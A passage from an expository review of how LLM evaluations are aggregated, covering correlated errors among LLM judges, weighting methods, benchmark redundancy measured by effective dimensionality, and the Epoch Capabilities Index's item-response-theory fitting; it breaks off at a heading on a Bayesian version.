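Errors in an answer key can also make judges appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so a tester who finds a unanimous "error" should check the answer key before concluding that the judges are wrong.

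### Newer judges and the choice of the best one

Kohli's judges are no longer the strongest available. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on the same three ChaosNLI datasets. The 32 judges were worth 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. These figures imply mean error correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, which are higher than for Kohli's nine judges. Part of the increase may come from the choice of models, because the 32 models came from only ten developers.

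The count depends on what the panel is for. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing the whole spread of human opinion on each item, rather than just the most popular label. Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would raise these numbers by at most 0.12.

The newer panel also did slightly better relative to its best member. It was less accurate than that judge on MNLI (68.6% vs. 72.0%) and slightly less accurate on AlphaNLI (93.0% vs. 93.5%), but more accurate on SNLI (86.5% vs. 85.3%).

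In both studies, identifying the best judge required knowing the correct answers. The best judge also changes with the task. Among Kohli's nine judges, Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI. Among the 32 newer judges, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

A tester with no labelled items should therefore compare the panel with a typical judge. The 32 judges averaged 66.0%, 81.2% and 90.6% on the three datasets, and the panel beat these averages by between 2 and 6 points. With 200 labelled items, a tester could measure each judge's accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points, which is enough to rule out the weak judges but not to find the best one.

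Choosing a panel's members by accuracy alone is not ideal either. Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower but made different errors. In all eight cases, they found a replacement that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They searched thousands of panels and measured accuracy on the same items they used for the search, so gains this small might not hold on new items.

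### Shared errors across model families

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem across a much larger set of models, more than 350 according to Kohli. They measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On some benchmarks this happened 60% of the time, whereas two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

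This measure doesn't count two models as similar just because both are usually right. But it treats all wrong answers alike. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so good models may choose those for good reasons.

They found more agreement between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. The second finding is a problem for panels, because replacing weak judges with strong ones may also make the judges' errors more alike. Kohli's results fit this, since a panel of the most accurate judge from each of seven families provided 1.93 effective votes, while an average set of seven judges provided 2.09.

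Kohli found that sharing a model family had little effect on how correlated two judges' errors were. The mean correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The panel had only two same-family pairs, so this is weak evidence against the larger study. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge per developer. Requiring different developers made the judges' errors slightly more diverse on two datasets and had no effect on the third. Choosing judges from different developers is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a tester still has to measure the error correlations.

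### Weighting the judges

If some judges are better than others or repeat one another's mistakes, a weighted vote might do better than a simple majority. Kohli tried three kinds of weighting. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. The second weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. The third gives less weight to judges whose errors correlate with those of other judges.

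The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. The third closed 21% of it on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Kohli concludes that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about 2.2 votes. That is too strong as a general claim, because the effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average. Suppose one judge's score is the answer's quality plus a bias towards length, and another's is the quality plus twice that bias. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so by this measure the two judges count as one vote. Yet doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives the quality exactly. Choosing such weights requires knowing how strongly the bias affects each judge, which is difficult to find out.

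*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate this from the scores alone. The method assumes that a few hidden influences act on many judges at once, one being the answer's true quality and the others shared biases. For numerical scores, it starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows which judges' scores still vary together when the other judges' scores are held fixed. It splits this inverse matrix into a part for direct links between particular judges and a part for the hidden influences. It then treats the strongest hidden influence as quality and weights each judge by how strongly that influence affects it. A second version, for verdicts and preferences, also uses how scores from three separate groups of judges vary together.

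The method assumes that the strongest influence on the scores is quality. The scores alone can't confirm this, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when there is reason to doubt it. On a set of peer reviews, one influence that the method classed as a bias correlated at 0.49 with review length, which is at least a plausible bias.

They tested the method on 12 tasks, using 11 to 20 small judges with at most 14 billion parameters each. On all six scoring tasks it came closer to human ratings than any of the four other methods they tried, and its error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a plain average. On the other six tasks, the version for verdicts and preferences beat every rival method on five and lost to an older method on the sixth, by 73.1% to 73.5%. The version for numerical scores did worse than a plain average on three of those six.

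These results are compatible with Kohli's. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, CARE, with other ways of combining the same judges, while Kohli used the best single judge and a hypothetical panel of independent judges as points of comparison. Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit as other weightings but did not test it.

### Grading answers and ranking models

Apartsin and Aperstein report a much better result for weighting. In CoEval, language models write questions for a task, answer them and grade one another's answers. The system gives more weight to questions on which the models' scores differ widely and to judges that agree with the rest of the panel, and it needs no correct answers to set either weight.

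To check the method, Apartsin and Aperstein ranked thirteen models on science questions with known answers. Ranking by a plain average of the judges' scores gave a rank correlation of 0.88 with the models' true accuracy, and weighting both questions and judges raised this to 0.95. By a second measure of rank agreement, the weighting put about four more of the 78 pairs of models in the right order. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, so many of the pairs were easy to order.

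Most of the gain came from weighting the questions. Weighting only the questions gave 0.94, and weighting only the judges gave 0.92. Nearly half of the questions received almost no weight, because the models all scored about the same on them. The remedies Kohli tried, by contrast, changed only how the judges' votes were combined.

CoEval's results for grading individual answers look much more like Kohli's. On 900 answers to coding and summarization tasks, the average of four judges had a correlation of 0.238 with a crude reference measure based on how closely an answer resembles a stored text. Weighting the judges raised the correlation only to 0.246, while the best single judge reached 0.31. In another test, three leading models graded three models' answers to each of 191 science questions and agreed on every verdict, so the panel was exactly as accurate as any one of them.

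Both patterns can hold because a ranking averages over many answers. Suppose a panel is right 72% of the time about whether an answer is correct, whichever model wrote it. The panel will then mark 54.4% of answers correct for a model that gets 60% right, and 50% for a model that gets 50% right. The models stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4.4, so the tester needs about five times as many questions to be equally sure the gap is real.

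The panel can rank models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between models. In the example, the panel accepts 28% of wrong answers. If it accepted 43% of the weaker model's wrong answers because of their style, that model would get credit for 57.5% of its answers and rank above the stronger one.

Weighting judges by agreement does not protect against a shared bias, because judges with the same bias agree with one another. When Apartsin and Aperstein added judges that scored at random to a panel of four good ones, the random judges received almost no weight. When they added five judges that all shared one error, those five outnumbered the good judges and received all the weight, which reversed the ranking.

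Kohli's correlations therefore don't show that panels rank models badly, nor do CoEval's rankings show that judges err independently. To find out whether a panel's errors depend on the model, a tester can have people grade a sample of each model's answers and compare their scores with the panel's. Verga and colleagues did this on two sets of multi-step questions. The gap between the panel's score and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 judging alone. That spread implies that the panel's error in comparing two models would typically be about 3 points, which is small enough to separate models 10 points apart but not models 2 points apart. Using more questions would reduce only the part of this error due to chance.

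## Leaderboard studies: how many independent signals there are

Kohli could count the independent votes in a panel of judges because an answer key showed which verdicts were wrong. A public leaderboard is a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, but no answer key for the models' true abilities. Researchers can still ask how many distinct patterns the table contains. If every benchmark put the models in the same order with similar gaps, a reader would learn little more from six columns than from one.

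### Principal components and effective dimensionality

Principal component analysis finds patterns in how benchmark scores vary together across models. It treats each model as a point in space, with one coordinate per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and a model's position along it is a weighted total of its scores. If all the benchmarks correlate positively, all the weights have the same sign, so this component resembles an overall score. The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and it usually contrasts some benchmarks with others. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, and the shares add up to 100%.

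With two positively correlated benchmarks on the same scale, the first component is the sum of the two scores and the second is the difference. If the benchmarks correlate at *r*, their shares of the variance are (1 + *r*)/2 and (1 − *r*)/2. A correlation of 0.5 gives 75% and 25%.

Effective dimensionality turns the shares into a count:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

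where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the shares of the *k* components. If one component accounts for all the variance, the result is 1, and if six components have equal shares, it is 6. Suppose the shares are 75, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2%. Their squares are 0.5625, 0.0100, 0.0036, 0.0016, 0.0009 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.579, and 1/0.579 is 1.7. The last five components hold a quarter of the variance between them but raise the count only from 1 to 1.7.

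When all the benchmarks are on a common scale, their effective dimensionality is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*), where *k* is the number of benchmarks and *q* is the mean squared correlation between pairs. For example, six benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.7 have an effective dimensionality of 1.7.

This formula resembles the one for the effective number of signals, but it uses squared correlations between scores instead of correlations between errors. Six accurate tests of one ability with independent errors would provide six independent signals about that ability, but their effective dimensionality would be close to 1 because their scores would nearly agree. A low effective dimensionality therefore does not by itself show that the tests share errors. Because the correlations are squared, a correlation of −0.7 lowers the effective dimensionality as much as one of 0.7.

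### Six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated effective dimensionality for 22 benchmarks and collections of benchmarks. Their largest group of models comes from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face launched for openly available models in June 2024. In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on the company's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired", and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as archived. The results therefore describe an earlier generation of open models.

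Version 2 had six benchmarks: IFEval (following precise instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, GPQA, MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro. Across 4,576 models, the first component accounted for 75.6% of the variance. The effective dimensionality was 1.7 for the full set and ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 in seven subsets of the models, chosen by family, openness or size.

BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, which stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in the subsets. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which had the weakest correlations with the other benchmarks, changed it by 0.30.

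Sha and Zhao then checked how well smaller sets of benchmarks reproduced the ranking from all six. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Benchmarks kept | Kendall correlation with the full ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 97% |
| IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, MMLU-Pro | 0.943 | 97% |
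| IFEval, MATH, MuSR | 0.837 | 92% |
| The worst set of four | 0.764 | 88% |

Without MMLU-Pro, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth place. Further down, 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The Kendall correlation can be as high as 0.946 despite these changes because most pairs of models on such a long list are far apart and easy to order.

Dropping MMLU-Pro reduced the weight of whatever it shares with BIG-Bench Hard from two sixths to one fifth, which could have changed the leader even if MMLU-Pro held no unique information. The best set of four probably includes both near-duplicates for the same reason. The full ranking counts their common part twice, so a smaller set reproduces it best by also counting that part twice.

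Changing the weights directly had a similar effect at the top. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH. When every way of dividing the weight was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of these weightings are more uneven than any a publisher would choose. When the weights typically stayed within about 5 percentage points of an equal 17%, the leader changed in 12% of draws. This is compatible with Dawes's results, which don't settle the order of nearly tied models.

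### Counts from single items

The effective dimensionality can be much higher when each item has its own column. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, and the pass-or-fail results of 153 models on them had an effective dimensionality of 29. Part of this comes from chance, because luck affects each result independently and so adds variance in every direction. Sha and Zhao simulated pass-or-fail results from models with a known number of abilities and found that the formula overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. It still ranked the simulated datasets almost perfectly by their true number of abilities.

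Sha and Zhao ran two checks on the 29. First, they shuffled the results to break any link between tasks. Only eight components of the real data were larger than the shuffled data would usually produce, and the eighth was larger by 3%. Second, they split the models into random halves and compared the components from each half. The first component had an average correlation of 0.86 between halves, the second 0.69, and the rest less than 0.5. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, although only the first clearly is by this second check.

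The count also depends on the number of models and on how finely the scores are divided. BigCodeBench's count fell from 29 with all 153 models to 7 with 10 of them. For MMLU-Pro, the count from single items was 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 in a larger dataset with 118. The count from its 14 subject scores was only 1.1, so the benchmark can look broad or narrow depending on which figure is reported.

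Sha and Zhao describe effective dimensionality as an upper bound on breadth, but it can also be too low. It was 1.5 for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call software functions correctly. On the same data, a standard method that compares components with those of random data found three components. Because the formula for effective dimensionality squares each component's share, two small but real components may add little to the result when a third is large.

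Topic labels predicted neither count well. Tasks from a single programming library had an effective dimensionality of 18, compared with 19 for the same number of tasks from seven libraries. Differences in difficulty, the libraries used and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how closely results on pairs of tasks correlated. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to differences in the tasks' logic, but some of it must be chance, because correlations between single pass-or-fail items are noisy.

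### Why a correlation can change sign

MATH and MuSR correlate at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models with public scores for each subtask. Both figures can be right, because a correlation depends on which models are included.

Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size. In a set with a wide range of sizes, the large models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which raises the correlation. Among models of similar size, this common cause has little effect, and differences in training matter more. Models whose training favours mathematics might then be worse at reasoning about stories. The subset did contain mostly larger models, with 111 between 14 and 35 billion parameters and another 50 above that.

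Sha and Zhao's own figures suggest that size is not the main reason for the reversal. With size held constant, the correlation was still 0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset. If size explained the reversal, these two figures should be close. The correlation was also positive in all seven subsets they took from the full leaderboard, some of which grouped models by size. They acknowledge that selection or styles of training may also have contributed.

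Selection alone can create a negative correlation. Suppose the 188 models all have similar totals on the two benchmarks, perhaps because people rarely publish detailed results for weak models. Among models with the same total, a higher score on one benchmark means a lower score on the other.

This selection would have to be severe to produce a correlation of −0.64 on its own. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. Selection that left the difference unchanged would have to cut the variance of the sum to 0.22, which would reduce the standard deviation of the totals to about a quarter of its original value. Differences in training therefore probably played a part too.

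### The ceiling on a composite of two benchmarks

Two benchmarks that correlate weakly or negatively are hard to represent with one number. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and they correlate at *r*. The covariance of their sum with either benchmark is 1 + *r*, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2*r*. The correlation between the sum and either benchmark is therefore

(1 + *r*) / √(2 + 2*r*) = √((1 + *r*)/2)

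Giving one benchmark more weight raises its correlation with the composite and lowers the other's. So no composite with positive weights can have a correlation above this value with both benchmarks.

BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96, so the ceiling is 0.99 and their average represents both almost perfectly. For two unrelated benchmarks, the ceiling is 0.71. For MATH and MuSR, it is 0.87 using the full leaderboard's correlation of 0.5, but only 0.42 using the subset's correlation of −0.64. The two MATH and MuSR ceilings are approximate because the formula applies to ordinary correlations and Sha and Zhao measured rank correlations.

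An average of MATH and MuSR would therefore be a reasonable summary for someone choosing among all 4,576 models, but a poor one for someone choosing among the 188, who would do better to look at the two scores separately.

### Agent benchmarks and the effect of noise

The Open LLM Leaderboard tested models on questions and short tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores on longer agent tasks vary more independently. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, including software repair, financial research and scientific computing. Each model ran with two harnesses, which gave 16 configurations. A harness is the software through which a model uses tools and carries out commands.

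The first component accounted for 67.1% of the variance. The second accounted for 10.1% and completely separated the eight configurations that used the developer's own harness from the eight that used a common one. No other component reached 6%. These shares imply an effective dimensionality of about 2.1, even though the study had nine times as many benchmarks as the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Shi and colleagues also counted independent signals by building up a set of benchmarks one at a time. At each step, they added the benchmark whose highest absolute correlation with any benchmark already in the set was lowest. Twelve benchmarks entered the set before that correlation reached 0.7. They conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent signal.

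The counts of 2 and 12 describe the same scores. They can differ because a benchmark that correlates at 0.6 with several others falls below the threshold but can still mostly follow the first component. The threshold is a convention. At a correlation of 0.7, each benchmark explains only about half of the other's variance.

Some of the 12 may also have qualified because they are noisy. If two benchmarks measure the same ability with independent errors, their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, that is 0.67, so the noisier one would count as independent. The procedure selects for low correlations, so it favours noisy benchmarks. The first one selected, CodePDE, has only five tasks, and two others, SLDBench and CyberGym, have only eight and ten.

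With so few configurations, the correlations are also imprecise. Two unrelated benchmarks tested on 16 independent configurations would typically show a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative, by chance. The 16 here come from eight models, so they aren't independent and the error is probably larger.

Shi and colleagues also hid half of the scores and predicted them from the rest, which led to a different selection of benchmarks. BFCL and StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, were among the easiest to predict, with typical errors of 3 percentage points, yet both are among the 12 supposedly independent benchmarks. One likely reason is that the models' scores on these two are close together, so a prediction can be nearly right for every model without ranking the models correctly.

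### What robotics benchmarks have in common

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, asked what makes up the shared part of the scores. They collected results for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as judging where objects are. About 70% of the scores came from published reports, and they ran the remaining tests themselves.

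All 66 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.49 on average, and the first component accounted for 55.2% of the variance. Two pairs were close substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which test understanding of positions and depth in images, correlated at 0.88. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which test whether a model can point to a place in an image, correlated at 0.86.

When Navasardyan and Davtyan averaged each of these pairs into one column, the pairs' combined weight fell from a third to a fifth, and 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the overall ranking. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model for robots, fell nine places, and the general-purpose GPT-4o rose nine. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the new ranking is correct, since which pairs to merge is also a choice. The clone-robust weights that Berriaud and Wattenhofer proposed would make a similar correction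 gradually, without a cutoff.

Navasardyan and Davtyan calculated the first component of nine measures of general capability, including tests of document reading and graduate-level science, to find out what the 12 robotics benchmarks share. That component had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the first component of the robotics benchmarks. They then removed from each robotics score the part that general capability could predict. The average size of the correlations between robotics benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6.

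The two pairs of substitutes still correlated at about 0.8, and Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that each pair measures the same specific ability. Answer format may also explain the correlation between the two pointing tests, which are the only ones of the 12 benchmarks that require image coordinates rather than multiple-choice answers. A model that has learned to give coordinates in the expected form would score higher on both, even if it was no better at understanding where things are.

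At the other extreme, scores on the remaining eleven benchmarks predicted only 32% of the variance in scores on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Navasardyan and Davtyan note that such a benchmark may measure something distinct or may just be noisy. Running it repeatedly with different prompts and random seeds would help show which.

### Wasted duplication or one ability measured well

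Sha and Zhao divide the leaderboard's effective dimensionality of 1.7 by its six benchmarks, conclude that only 28% of the scores carry independent information, and regard the rest as redundant. But agreement between the parts of a test also makes its total reliable. If the 12 robotics benchmarks were parallel tests, their average correlation of 0.49 would give their total a reliability of 0.92 under the Spearman–Brown formula.

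How to interpret correlated benchmarks depends on how people use the score. They can serve as repeated measurements of general capability. But if five of six benchmarks mostly follow one component, citing a model's lead on all six as evidence of broad skill overstates the case.

A second benchmark can improve precision even if it nearly duplicates the first. If BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro measure one ability equally well with independent noise, their correlation of 0.96 implies that the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.20, on a scale where the models' scores have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the two benchmarks lowers the noise to 0.14. This makes no difference when the models are far apart, but it could help to separate two models near the top. A tester might get the same gain more easily by adding questions to one of the benchmarks.

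This argument assumes that the benchmarks agree because they measure the same ability, but a shared error would produce the same correlation, as with the judges who favour long answers. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, for example, might both reward models whose training text contained similar exam questions. Navasardyan and Davtyan's comparison with outside tests is stronger evidence than any count of components, because it links about half of the agreement between the robotics benchmarks to something that tests outside robotics also measure. The outside tests could still share an error with the benchmarks. None of the 12 benchmarks measures success on a physical robot, so the audit can't show whether general capability or the more specific remainder matters more for that success.

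High correlations also don't show that two skills are the same. Models' scores on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, such as biology and economics, have an average correlation of 0.95. Sha and Zhao interpret this as a single ability to retrieve general knowledge. But developers usually train models on text about all these subjects together, so more training tends to raise a model's scores in all of them. A model trained on no biology would probably do badly in that subject alone, and a few such models would lower the correlation without any change to the benchmark.

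Controlled training could test this, for example by removing one subject from the training data and checking which scores fall. Published scores can reveal only skills on which the tested models differ. A skill that every model is equally bad at adds nothing to the effective dimensionality, even if a benchmark tests it.

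## Fitted capability indices: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Sha and Zhao could calculate principal components because every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard had been tested on the same six benchmarks. Published results for the leading models have many gaps. Developers stop running a benchmark once scores approach the maximum, and few people test models from 2023 on the benchmarks of 2026. A plain average of the available results would compare models on different tests, and a model could score higher just because it hadn't been tested on the hard ones.

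Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they often solve it with item response theory, which uses the students who sat both papers to put everyone on one scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one. They have no test in common, but model C takes both and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. C did better than A on the easy benchmark and worse than B on the hard one, so B ranks above A.

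The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this reasoning to a whole table of published scores. It treats each benchmark as a single question with a fractional score and gives each model one number.

### One curve per benchmark

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability (Epoch's name for latent ability), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula for single items, with a benchmark in place of the item, so an expected score of 50% again means that capability equals difficulty. If both benchmarks in the example above had a slope of 0.1, C would be 10 points above A and B 10 points above C, because σ(1) is 73%.

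Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

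The slope depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a few more points of capability take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. It is shallow if they range from trivial to very hard.

### How much a benchmark adds at each level

A steep benchmark separates models well, but only over a short range. To see how short, we need a figure for noise. In Epoch's present method, scores scatter around their expected value *p* with a standard deviation of 2*s*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, α*p*(1 − *p*), gives the approximate error in capability if a tester had only that one score:

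error in capability ≈ 2*s* / (α√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

The next table applies this to Epoch's two benchmarks, assuming that *s* is 10 percentage points for both.

| Capability | WeirdML, expected score | WeirdML, error in capability | ARC-AGI, expected score | ARC-AGI, error in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 5.0 points | 48% | 1.9 points |
| 155 | 68% | 5.4 points | 88% | 3.0 points |
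| 165 | 83% | 6.6 points | 98% | 7.6 points |
| 175 | 91% | 8.9 points | 99.8% | 21.4 points |

Psychometricians call the inverse of the squared error the information in a result. At 145 on the index, an ARC-AGI score carries about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score, but at 175 it carries only about a sixth as much as a WeirdML score. Once the leading models have saturated a benchmark, its results therefore hardly help to rank them, even if the benchmark was very useful two years earlier.

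The same thing happens with single questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a version of item response theory to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Their formula adds two parameters, *c* and *d*, to the item's discrimination *a* and difficulty *b*:

chance of a correct answer = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

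Here *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, for example by guessing. *d* is the highest chance any model can reach, which is below 1 if the item is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong.

On the fitted scale, item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3. If models can't guess the answer and no questions are faulty, the information in an answer is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the chance of a correct answer. When the discrimination is 1, an answer from a model two units above the item's difficulty gives 42% as much information as an answer from a model at that difficulty. When the discrimination is 2, it gives only 7% as much. Items that separate weak models from strong ones most sharply can therefore be nearly useless for ranking the strong models.

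Zhou and colleagues tested this by choosing small sets of items in several ways and comparing the resulting rankings with one from two sites where people vote for the better answer. For the strong models, which they ranked separately, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.24 with all the items and 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative ones. These values correspond to 13 and 20 pairs in the right order out of 21, which implies only seven models. When they chose items by discrimination alone, the strong models' scores did not vary.

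Only 7 of the 5,040 possible rankings put at least 20 of the 21 pairs in the right order, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though Zhou and colleagues tried eight selections. But the item parameters came from the same models' answers, with at most 12 results per item, and voters reward pleasant style as well as ability. With the weaker models included, the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. Most of the models date from 2024. These 11 benchmarks would probably be even easier for newer models, but the study can't show how well more recent benchmarks separate those models.

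### Fitting a table that is four-fifths empty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and employed two of its five authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights.

The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent settings, and others came from outside sources, which often ran different models with different supporting software. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

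They fitted the equation by least squares. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts each known score, squares each prediction's error, and adjusts all the numbers together until the sum of the squared errors stops falling. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite. Without it, a model with perfect scores on every benchmark it took would get an infinite capability.

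This procedure leaves the zero point and the unit undetermined. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction either. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. WinoGrande is a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The public index sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 points. Because the zero point is arbitrary on both scales, ratios between scores are meaningless, and scores of 130 and 150 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

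Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. If every model so far has scored near zero on a benchmark, all the results lie on the flat part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties predict nearly the same scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### A check against time horizons

A good fit to benchmark scores could reflect an error that the benchmarks share, so the paper also compared its capability estimates with an outside measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked its predictions on the rest.

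The result was an *R*² of 0.85. *R*² is 1 if predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the average, and can be negative on held-out data if they are worse. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared at least five models with METR's data. Used one at a time, these 18 had a median *R*² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, had negative values.

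Six benchmarks had a higher *R*² than the index's 0.85, including FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, at 0.97. But each of the six covered at most 13 models, about half as many as the index, and an *R*² from so few models can be very high or very low by chance. The index's *R*² is also imprecise, because it comes from only about ten held-out models. The index's main advantage in this comparison is therefore that it covers more models.

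One weakness of the criterion is that capabilities and time horizons both rose steadily with release date, so almost any measure of progress would correlate with METR's figures across several years of models. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released in the same few months has the longest time horizon.

### What the residuals reveal

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the equation predicts. Ho and colleagues found that the equation fitted well on benchmarks with many results, with an average *R*² of 0.81 for those with more than 40 scores. The equation had been fitted to these same scores, so the figure is only weak evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

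Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images. Differences in how outside testers ran the models could also have contributed.

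Models with nearly equal index values can score very differently on a single test. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI listed seven model configurations with index values between 136.2 and 136.9. Their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, ranged from 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended thinking to 51% for a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. The two highest scores came from models trained to reason at length before answering, which helps more in mathematics than in many other tasks. The index would have been little help in choosing among the seven for mathematics.

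Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

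### The Bayesian version

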